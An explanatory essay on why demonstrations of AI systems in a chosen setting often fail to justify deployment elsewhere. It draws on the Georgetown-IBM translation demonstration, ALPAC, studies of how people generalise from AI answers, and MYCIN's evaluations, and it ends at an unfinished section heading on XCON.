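# When a Demonstration in One Domain Is Used to Justify Deployment in Another

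## What does a demonstration show, and what does deployment need?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually show a new system working in a limited setting before anyone depends on it. The setting may be a handful of selected sentences, a closed test track or an archive of old medical images. Buyers, officials and investors then have to judge from that success how well the system will work where the inputs are messier and mistakes do more harm. Many have treated the demonstration as reason enough to go ahead. The capability carried over in some cases but failed in others as soon as the setting changed.

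### Basic terms

An imaginary product can illustrate most of the vocabulary: a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays.

A *demonstration* shows what a system can do under conditions its presenters choose, such as when the company's staff run the program on twenty X-rays at a trade fair. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For this program, it might be 2,000 archived X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, scored by the share the program labels correctly. *Deployment* is the use of a system for real work, where its errors have consequences, as when a clinic starts sending patients home based on the program's output. A careful clinic would first run a *field trial*, which tests the system in the place where it will be used, with the real users and cases there. The clinic's own nurses might run the program on every patient for a month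 while a radiologist still made the decisions.

A *domain* is a kind of task together with its inputs, users, environment and stakes. Researchers studying a teaching hospital's archive, with nobody's health at risk, are working in a different domain from nurses examining walk-in patients at a rural clinic, even though both groups read chest X-rays. The evidence comes from the *source domain*, and the *target domain* is where someone intends to use the system. *Transfer* means that a capability shown in the source domain holds in the target domain, so that the system finds tuberculosis as well in the clinic as it did in the archive.

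*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. For example, the clinic's old portable machine may produce blurrier pictures than the hospital's. The *base rate*, the share of cases that have the condition being detected, can also shift, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the program catches 90% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If half of 10,000 archived X-rays show the disease, the program flags 4,500 sick patients and 250 healthy ones, and about 95% of its alarms are right. If only 1% of 10,000 clinic visitors have the disease, the same program flags 90 sick people and 495 healthy ones, and about 15% of its alarms are right.

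Engineers of automated vehicles write down some of these limits in advance as an *operational design domain*, the conditions (places, roads, weather, speeds) in which an automated system is meant to work. For a campus shuttle, it might be one loop of road, in daylight and dry weather, below 30 km/h. A faultless year there is good evidence that the shuttle works under those conditions, but very little evidence that it would work on a motorway in snow.

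### Three claims

"It works" can mean that a system did a task once, that it does the task reliably in the source domain, or that it will do the task reliably in the target domain. A demonstration proves only the first, for which one honest run is enough. Testing the second requires running the system on many cases from the source domain, without picking the easy ones, and counting the failures, as a good benchmark can. Deployment in a new domain needs the third, which concerns cases that nobody has tried. Support for it has to come from results in the target domain or from a good argument that the differences between the two domains do not affect the outcome. The reliability needed also depends on the stakes. For example, a rough translation may suit a scientist skimming foreign journals but be useless for a treaty.

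When the same name is used for what a model demonstrated and what a deployment needs, it is easy to assume that one establishes the other. Brett Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses a model that does well on legal questions when the test supplies the relevant text. An evaluator could describe that success as general legal reasoning or, more narrowly, as answering legal questions about supplied text. Both descriptions fit every item on the test, but only the broader one suggests that the model could write a memo that requires finding current authority and comparing sources. More questions of the original kind may not show which description is right. The test also scored the model alone, while a law firm would use an application built around it and have a lawyer check the output. Reynolds argues that each step from the test score to the firm's use needs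 its own evidence, and that the connections between the steps need checking as well.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

An early and well-documented case of using a demonstration in one domain to justify deployment in another began at IBM's New York headquarters on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM, and the linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules. The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page the next day.

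The system had only 250 dictionary entries (word stems and endings) and six rules, according to the historian John Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Each entry carried numerical codes. Following the rules, the program compared the codes of neighbouring entries to choose between two English words or to reverse the order of two items. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* could be translated as "coal" or "angle". Its code sent the program to the next entry, the word's ending, where *-a* selected "angle" and *-ya* selected "coal". No entry had more than two English equivalents, and the program looked for clues only in adjacent items.

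Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, also examined the more than sixty sentences used. They were mostly from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". None contained a negative, asked a question or joined two clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The program did translate sentences that followed these patterns, and with more nouns in its dictionary it could have handled more of them. About twenty sentences dealt with other topics. The team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for these, so there was no prospect of extending them to Russian in general. Journalists much preferred this group, and nearly every newspaper quoted "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

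Dostert told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation might well be a fact in important fields of several languages, and that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. He called the event a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, implying that the machine was primitive but that great progress would follow.

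Georgetown did not receive its first grant until June 1956, apparently because Soviet researchers had read about the demonstration and built a system of their own. The Central Intelligence Agency supplied the funds through the National Science Foundation, with some $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The new group, with more than twenty researchers, studied the coding of the 1954 system for a few months and then abandoned it, so the demonstration had helped to fund a project that did not use the demonstrated system.

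In 1964 the government sponsors of translation research asked for an outside judgement from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed human editors, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The committee also cited a test of the US Air Force's system, in which readers of unedited physics translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

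The printed samples, from a Russian article on space biology, show the trouble more clearly. The Air Force's system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". A system descended from Georgetown's later work translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Words with several meanings had not been a problem in 1954, because Garvin needed only the meanings that suited the chosen sentences.

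ALPAC saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and called the early results on selected text "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. He also corrects its best-known figure, $20 million of government spending over ten years. That total included computer equipment, conferences and loosely related linguistics, and spending on American translation research was probably nearer $12–13 million.

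Hutchins criticizes the ALPAC committee for comparing the 1954 sentences with the output of general-purpose systems, as though the field had gone backwards. The criticism is reasonable, since the 1954 sentences were prepared for a demonstration, while the general-purpose systems were translating unprepared text. But it is a little harsh, because ALPAC described the earlier sentences as simple or selected and added in a footnote that excellent output on such text had no practical significance.

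### How a demonstration can mislead

Some demonstrations misrepresent how well a system works even in its source domain. At a 1961 conference in Teddington, England, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to found a company, presented excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda but refused to try the system on any other Russian text. Hutchins considers this a clear deception. The audience could not even conclude that the system translated Pravda well. The 1954 demonstration on general-interest sentences was a milder case. The program really ran, but spectators could not have known that its codes fitted those sentences and few others.

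A demonstration can also represent the source domain accurately and still mislead, because the target domain differs. The 1954 chemistry sentences come close to this. The program could translate sentences with that structure, but chemistry journals are full of sentences with other structures.

A demonstration tailored to particular inputs soon fails if the audience supplies its own. Letting the audience choose helps much less when the demonstration is honest but in the wrong domain, because they may choose new inputs of the same easy kind. In that case, someone has to test the system on the kinds of cases it would handle in deployment.

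### The first-step fallacy

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appointed the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, and he became one of the field's sharpest critics. He called the reasoning behind forecasts like Dostert's the fallacy of the first step. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts his observation that when a computer does something badly that nobody thought it could do at all, people assume it needs only more engineering to do it well. He thought the step from not doing a task to doing it badly was usually much smaller than the step from doing it badly to doing it correctly.

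At a symposium in 1967, Bar-Hillel used chess as his example, arguing that six or seven good opening moves do not show that a program will play the rest of the game well. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT had praised a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Bar-Hillel conceded in public that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program, which followed the standard openings flawlessly, answering within a second or so. On the tenth move he created what would now be called a distribution shift by deliberately playing a move that no expert would recommend. After about a minute and a half, the program made a blunder that would have lost the game.

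In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) found that AI research of the preceding decade had repeatedly succeeded at simple, mechanical tasks, raised great expectations, and then failed at more complicated tasks. By 2012 he had traced these mistaken expectations to the assumption that every improvement lies on a single continuum ending in full machine intelligence, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

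The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, restated the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3, which people had hailed as first steps towards something much broader. Mitchell also explained that narrow success may not extend further because a system may learn statistical shortcuts that give correct answers on the data at hand but fail on inputs that differ from it. Her main concern was progress towards human-level AI, which is a larger step than moving a working product from one use to another, but both inferences assume that the new problems resemble those already solved.

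Some first steps have led to the goal. Dreyfus called enthusiasm for the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine, a perfect illustration of the fallacy. In 1963 Rosenblatt had announced a machine that would listen to any conversation and type it out, and he expected it to be running by that autumn. He was wrong by decades, but the perceptron was, in Mitchell's words, a "rudimentary precursor" of the deep neural networks that now power speech recognition. Dreyfus had granted in a note that a sufficiently complex network might in theory learn. GPT-3 is another difficult example for the sceptics, because its successors can do many things it could not.

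In other cases people reached the goal by a different method. Stuart Shieber, in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, imagines a Renaissance prize for human-powered flight that goes to a man with big springs on his shoes, after which everyone spends twenty-five years making springs. Human-powered flight was achieved centuries later, without springs. Machine translation is a somewhat similar case. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates its revival to new approaches in the 1980s, and Mitchell counts it among the successes of deep networks since about 2010.

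Identifying the fallacy therefore shows that a forecast lacks support, not that it is false. Pessimists can make the same mistake. Bar-Hillel cited the failures of machine translation in doubting that computers would match human intelligence, but that conclusion had no better support than Dostert's five-year forecast. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation research, was more careful when ALPAC asked for his opinion. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would obtain the knowledge it required.

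## Why do demonstrations persuade people that a system will work elsewhere?

A demonstration covers only the cases tested. Anyone who concludes that the system will work on other cases is also judging that those cases are similar enough. In the 1980s, sociologists began to study how engineers and the public make this judgement about missiles, trains and aircraft. More recently, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people make the same judgement about AI.

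### Judging that a test resembles the use

In *Testing – One, Two, Three ... Testing!* (1993), the sociologist Trevor Pinch described how people project from a test to actual use. Engineers who run an engine on a bench, for example, use the result to predict how it will behave in an aircraft. The prediction is sound only if the bench and the flight are alike in the ways that affect the engine, and the bench result cannot establish that by itself. Pinch's account also covers tests after an accident, when investigators must judge whether a laboratory has reproduced the conditions in which a part failed. A critic can therefore accept everything that happened in a test and still reject the conclusion by naming a difference between the test and the use.

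*From Kwajalein to Armageddon?* (Donald MacKenzie, 1989) describes a dispute over whether tests of American nuclear missiles showed how accurate they would be in a war. The US Air Force tested its intercontinental missiles by firing them from California at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war it would have fired them north over the Arctic, from silos in the middle of the country. Critics mostly accepted the measurements from Kwajalein, but doubted that missiles would be as accurate on a route where the Earth's gravity varies differently, or without the preparations for a test flight. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, told Congress in 1974 that nobody could know how accurate the missiles would be in a real war. Guidance specialists replied that they understood the variations in gravity well enough to correct for them.

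Some of the doubters supported crewed bombers, which competed with missiles for money, so they had good reason to stress the differences between a test and a war. Even so, some projections from tests to war could be better supported than others. Surveyors could measure gravity along the polar route, so data could settle that part of the argument, but nobody could rehearse the launch of hundreds of missiles during a nuclear attack.

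In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie observed that the people most confident in missile accuracy figures were a middle group, who were committed to the missiles and used the figures but had no part in producing them. The people who produced the figures knew the weak points and were somewhat unsure of the numbers, and opponents of the missiles were very unsure. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough". Investors and officials at a demonstration are often in the middle group's position, because they see the successful run but not the failed runs and adjustments that came before it.

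A similar disagreement continues over missile defence. Dodge (2013), in *Missile Defenses*, called it "a proven technology" because it had repeatedly succeeded in tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* disagrees because such systems depend on very complex software. Engineers make software reliable by using it in real operations and fixing the errors that appear, and even a slight change in operating conditions can cause new errors.

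### Experiments and displays

Pinch's argument applies to honest tests whose outcome is open. Harry Collins, in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), distinguished such experiments from displays, which presenters put on to convince an audience after earlier work has secured the outcome. The people running an experiment do not know what will happen, and they often disagree afterwards about what the result means. Collins worried that the public may mistake a display for an experiment.

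The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks. On 17 July 1984, it ran a 239-ton train into one at 100 miles an hour to show that the flasks were safe. Millions of people watched on television, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*, and the flask held. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, saying on camera that people who were not convinced by this were "not going to be convinced by anything".

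The engineers had little reason to be surprised that the flask survived. They had worked on the problem for about four years, run more than a hundred tests on components, model flasks and other pieces, and dropped a full-sized flask. Greenpeace objected that the board had chosen the locomotive, the flask and how they collided, and that a real accident might be worse. Collins argued that viewers had seen one flask survive one crash, while the case for the safety of all flasks in all likely accidents depended on engineering work they had not seen. He did not conclude that the flasks were dangerous.

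The other case came in December of the same year, when the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 in the California desert. Its fuel contained an additive meant to stop spilled kerosene from forming a fine, easily ignited mist. The organizers planned for the impact to tear open the wings without causing a large fire, but the aircraft came down crooked, hit the obstacles at the wrong angle and was engulfed in a fireball. On film the test looked like a failure, but specialists could argue that the crash had been harsher than planned and that ordinary fuel might have burned worse. The organizers had intended something close to a display, but the faulty landing turned it into an experiment with a disputed result.

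### What people infer from an AI's answers

An honest demonstration can still mislead if the audience generalizes badly from it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

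For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. The changes that did occur were fairly predictable. After training on the survey, BERT, a small language model, scored 0.81 at predicting them, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. It predicted that a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change someone's mind.

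Some of these inferences were reasonable but wrong. Participants who saw a model correctly answer a question about players swapping positions on a football team became more confident that it would also correctly answer a nearly identical question about another player. Llama-2 70B got the first question right but the second wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also explained why a better model can do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on every fixed test. But a user may correctly limit the first to arithmetic, where it is always right, and trust the second with all of mathematics. If the questions are split evenly between the three topics, the second model is then wrong a third of the time.

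To look for this effect in real models, the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of human beliefs. They scored eight language models on whether people would be confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and the weakest model, Alpaca 7B, scored 0.466. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would want 99% confidence before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

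Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the evidence that they score worse than smaller ones when the stakes are high is weak. The difference is small, and the scoring divides each model's total by the highest it could have reached, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit in the high-stakes setting for making fewer errors. Scores in that setting mostly reflect how confident people would be about questions the model gets wrong. That confidence is a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, which is a problem for anyone deploying either model.

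### Why the inference works for people

Teachers and employers regularly infer general ability from a few hard tasks, and they are often right. Someone who can solve differential equations almost certainly learned to add fractions first. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

A standard model from educational testing expresses this reasoning in a formula. A person's chance of succeeding at a task depends on *a* − *d*, where *a* is the person's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. Success on a task with a high *d* suggests a high *a*, and a high *a* predicts success on easier tasks. This inference holds only if the tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. If the order is different for an AI, its success on a task that people find hard is much weaker evidence that it will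 succeed on tasks they find easy.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person, but its success had no relation to human difficulty. They paid 222 participants to predict how a person would do and 911 to predict how ChatGPT would do. As problems became harder for humans, participants expected ChatGPT to do worse, though its accuracy did not fall. Their expectations for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as those for people. Participants also raised their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it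 fail an easy problem than a hard one. A presenter who demonstrates a system on a task that people find hard therefore raises expectations more than the success justifies.

The researchers also tested what happens when people have time to learn. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a task to a human or an AI, and saw the result of each. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easier tasks and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. Giving the easier tasks to humans and the harder ones to the AI would bring a 72% success rate, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. At the end, 34% of participants still gave everything to the AI when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the same AI appeared as a plain "black box". The experiment had only 117 participants, and the researchers chose the success rates to make overuse likely,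 so these percentages are weak evidence of how common the mistake is in workplaces.

Projection can also make people too pessimistic. In a field experiment with a chatbot for parents, about 900 participants saw useless answers that either misread the question in an understandable way or were bizarre. After the bizarre answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the understandable ones. Yet parents rated the two sets of answers as equally useless, and Raux told the podcast Colloquy that the chatbot's answers were helpful 95% of the time. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found a similar reaction. Participants rated an AI lower when it missed people near railway tracks, and about 12 points lower still when a human would have spotted the person easily.

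People only partly base their expectations of AI on human ability. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how another person or an AI would score. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy in each topic to the humans' accuracy. Participants still expected the AI's scores in different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's would, and feedback on its real scores did not fully correct this. They seem to have thought of intelligence as more general in an AI than in a person.

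### What newer studies add

People carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant's accuracy on each task was fixed. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates at about half the rate that probability theory prescribes.

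A system that is good at one task may be more likely to be good at the next, so Biswas and colleagues go too far when they say a rational user would start afresh with each task. Carrying over a third of a belief could be too much or too little, depending on how closely the system's abilities are related. The slow revision of beliefs is more worrying, because a wrong expectation from a demonstration would persist through many contrary results in use.

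Merely listing what a system can do has a smaller effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 Reddit users saw an assistant with either one function or three. Those who saw three functions considered it more versatile, but did not reliably find it more intelligent or trustworthy. The label "AI" may matter more. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants who believed that AI was helping them with a simple clicking task expected to perform better, but did not. None of them suspected deception, even when interviewers asked directly.

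Several studies have compared more closely what people and machines find difficult. *HUME* (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language, so people's sense of difficulty is a rough guide there. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of AI grading of short answers, the answers that human graders scored consistently were not reliably easier for language models, which had trouble with children's spelling, among other things. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reported extreme cases from word puzzles, such as "data" and "papa", which people found easily and models missed more than 92% of the time.

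The best current models make far fewer elementary mistakes, but still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across closely related questions. Someone who tried one easy question would probably see a correct answer and miss the inconsistency.

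*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes part of this unevenness to abilities that people have but current models lack or have only weakly. One is metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own work. People often notice and recover from mistakes partway through a long task, so observers may expect an AI that handles each step well to complete the whole task too.

### Who gains from a persuasive demonstration

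People who present a demonstration usually benefit when the audience generalizes broadly from it. The Central Electricity Generating Board needed the public to accept trains carrying nuclear fuel, and according to the magazine Discover, it staged the crash in response to public concern. Companies have products to sell. Tesla filmed its 2016 self-driving video on a route it had mapped beforehand, and after Watson won a television quiz show, IBM campaigned to bring the system into hospitals. Researchers need grants, as the Georgetown group did after its 1954 demonstration.

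Presenters can also influence how people generalize from a demonstration without faking any of it. The name and typing effect in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment are ordinary features of commercial chatbots, and companies have good reason to include them because they make the interface friendly and pleasant to use. In the experiment, they also made participants more likely to give the AI work that humans did better.

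Funders sometimes have their own reasons to believe a demonstration. The Central Intelligence Agency, which financed Georgetown's later work, needed to read Russian and could hardly ignore a Soviet translation programme. Buyers, however, bear the consequences of a system's errors. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), business leaders consistently name reliability as a major barrier to adopting AI, often ahead of cost. But *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users cannot tell which tasks it does well. Buyers can watch a demonstration in an afternoon, but finding out which tasks the system does well takes many trials on their own work.

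### The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations also have legitimate uses. A single honest success refutes the claim that a machine cannot do a task at all. The 1954 translation program did this for translation, even though its rules covered very little Russian. A failed demonstration can also be useful, because if a program cannot handle sentences that its own developers chose, nobody needs to spend money testing it on a scientific journal.

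Proper tests are expensive, and somebody has to pay for them before the results are in. A funder choosing between twenty proposals cannot run twenty field trials, so it makes sense to favour a team that has something working. The money may also produce knowledge that the public never notices. Tso, Vince and Young (2007) point out in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* that the media have often replayed the flask crash. But the same programme included earlier tests on components and model flasks. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* questions how much of the crash was for the cameras rather than the engineers, but accepts that destructive tests can supply data unavailable any other way.

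This defence supports paying for the next test, a much smaller commitment than deploying the system, and only if the system could fail that test. Dodge considers missile defence proven, but she wants the United States to keep testing it rigorously "even if it means that intercepts do not happen", because engineers learn from a failure in a well-designed test. Georgetown's 1962 attempt at useful translation was such a test, unlike the 1954 demonstration with its prepared sentences.

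## What happened when expert systems left the laboratory?

The builders of some early expert systems gave them tests they could fail, including some on cases chosen by outsiders. An *expert system* is a program that reasons with rules drawn from human specialists. In the 1970s, a Stanford University team built MYCIN, the best-known medical example, to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It scored slightly higher than Stanford's specialists in a blinded comparison, but no hospital used it routinely. XCON, which planned the assembly of computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, disappointed many people in its first year of use, but Digital kept improving it and made it part of the company's manufacturing.

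### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Doctors often have to treat a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. MYCIN's rules recorded how specialists narrow down the possibilities. Under one rule, slightly simplified, if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The number, called a *certainty factor*, expressed how strongly a specialist thought the evidence supported the conclusion, rather than a probability measured from patients.

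MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify the organism, it collected the rules that concluded with an identity and checked their conditions one at a time. If another rule could settle a condition, such as where the organism had entered the body, the program tried that rule next. Otherwise it asked the doctor. When all three conditions in the example were certain, *Bacteroides* received a certainty factor of 0.7. A second rule supporting the same conclusion with 0.4 would close 40% of the remaining gap to 1, giving 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The program then chose drugs to cover the likely organisms, taking account of allergies and other risks.

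MYCIN's builders wrote in their retrospective chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, that the system had a fixed list of 120 organisms. They were somewhat surprised that such a simple method was enough to match experts.

### Testing the advice

By 1973 the team had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, correcting the rules as problems appeared. The specialists on the project were impressed, but the team thought anecdotal praise was not enough. Another chapter by the builders, *The Problem of Evaluation*, describes the three formal studies that followed.

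In the first bacteremia study, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases and approved just under 75% of it. Critics objected that the judges worked where the program had been developed. Prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary between regions, so advice that suited Stanford might suit another hospital less well. For the second study, the team recruited five judges from Stanford and five from other centres to review 15 patients' charts. Approval was again about 75%, even though the team had refined the rules considerably. The team had wanted at least 90% approval before offering MYCIN for clinical use.

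It was unclear whether 75% approval was poor, because nobody had measured how often specialists approve of each other's prescriptions. The judges also knew the advice came from a computer, and some may have held it to a stricter standard. One commented that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

The third study addressed both problems. The team had by then added rules for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and did not assume that good results on bacteremia would carry over. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes how a physician unfamiliar with the program picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) prescribed treatment from the same written summaries.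 The county hospital's doctors counted as a ninth human prescriber, represented by the treatment they had actually given. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a program.

The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored lowest of the nine, at 30%. Neither MYCIN nor the county hospital's doctors ever failed to cover a treatable organism, but the doctors often prescribed several broad antibiotics where one or none would have been enough.

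These results support the claim that MYCIN's advice on such cases was about as good as a Stanford specialist's. They do not show that it was better, since MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the top faculty member received 50. Two judges picked at random would have disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. In a later analysis, the team had the judges score one another's prescriptions, and half the judges did better than any of the original prescribers, including MYCIN.

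The study also left out much of the work in a hospital. Somebody had already gathered and summarized the relevant facts, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that questions about doctors' acceptance, patient care, cost and legal liability remained open.

### Why hospitals did not use MYCIN

*The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine stages between designing an expert system and releasing it. MYCIN's studies belong to the fourth, which tests the quality of the advice. The fifth tests the system with its intended users, and MYCIN's builders wrote that essentially no expert system had been formally assessed at that stage. They had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did.

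*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mundane reasons why MYCIN's developers expected doctors to reject it. Most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for help. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes or an hour.

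There were also reasons closer to the research group. Two of the project's infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists preferred to work on new problems. Active research on MYCIN stopped in late 1978. Over the next five years, new antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections, and the unmaintained rules became badly out of date.

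The group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, around Stanford's cancer clinic, where it helped doctors manage chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. The team began by studying how information moved through the clinic. Doctors already filled in a paper form at each visit, so the designers put the form on the screen. A session took 5 to 7 minutes, and doctors could use the system on their own after half an hour's training. It entered limited clinical use in May 1981. The subject was also easier in one respect, since written treatment plans already contained much of the knowledge the program needed.

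### McCarthy's argument about common sense

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought programs like MYCIN had a deeper limitation. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually could not recognize when a case was outside it.

McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. Given this information, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. In another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy explained that the patient loses fluid while the drug is working, and that MYCIN could not represent two processes happening at once. Its rules went from facts about the patient to a treatment,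 without predicting what the treatment would do. The program had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death.

MYCIN did flag some unfamiliar inputs. If a doctor entered a bacterium missing from its list, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, the program returned "unrecognized response". This was inconvenient but fairly safe, because the doctor could see that something was wrong. The cholera case was more dangerous because the program accepted the name of the bacterium and gave a confident answer that left out the urgent part of the treatment.

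McCarthy did not claim this made MYCIN useless. He expected a physician to know that a cholera patient needs fluids, and when a questioner pressed him in *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said it was "not clear" whether MYCIN itself needed common sense. His example shows what the program would do with such a case, not harm to a real patient. But relying on the doctor is less reassuring when the users are those Yu and colleagues had in mind, physicians with limited experience of a particular infection, who know about dehydration but may not notice a subtler omission.

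### Reusing the reasoning engine

MYCIN's medical rules were separate from the part of the program that applied them, so its developers could remove the rules and keep the rest as a tool called EMYCIN ("Essential MYCIN"). Specialists in other fields could then supply their own rules. SACON, for example, was built with EMYCIN and advised engineers on analysing the strength of structures.

PUFF, one of the medical successes, interpreted breathing tests for lung disease. Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco used it routinely, with a physician reviewing the reports. PUFF fitted into existing work much better than MYCIN did, because the laboratory already made the measurements and a doctor already had to write an interpretation of them.

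EMYCIN transferred MYCIN's method of reasoning, but none of its skill with infections. PUFF's accuracy depended on its own rules and had to be evaluated separately. The builders also concluded that the method suited only certain problems. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a suitable problem required choosing from a list of known explanations, using data collected at one moment rather than through continuous monitoring. It also had to be narrow enough for a limited vocabulary to describe every case. That last condition partly answers McCarthy, because a program is less likely to meet a case outside its field if the laboratory sends it only one kind of test.

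### XCON in the factory

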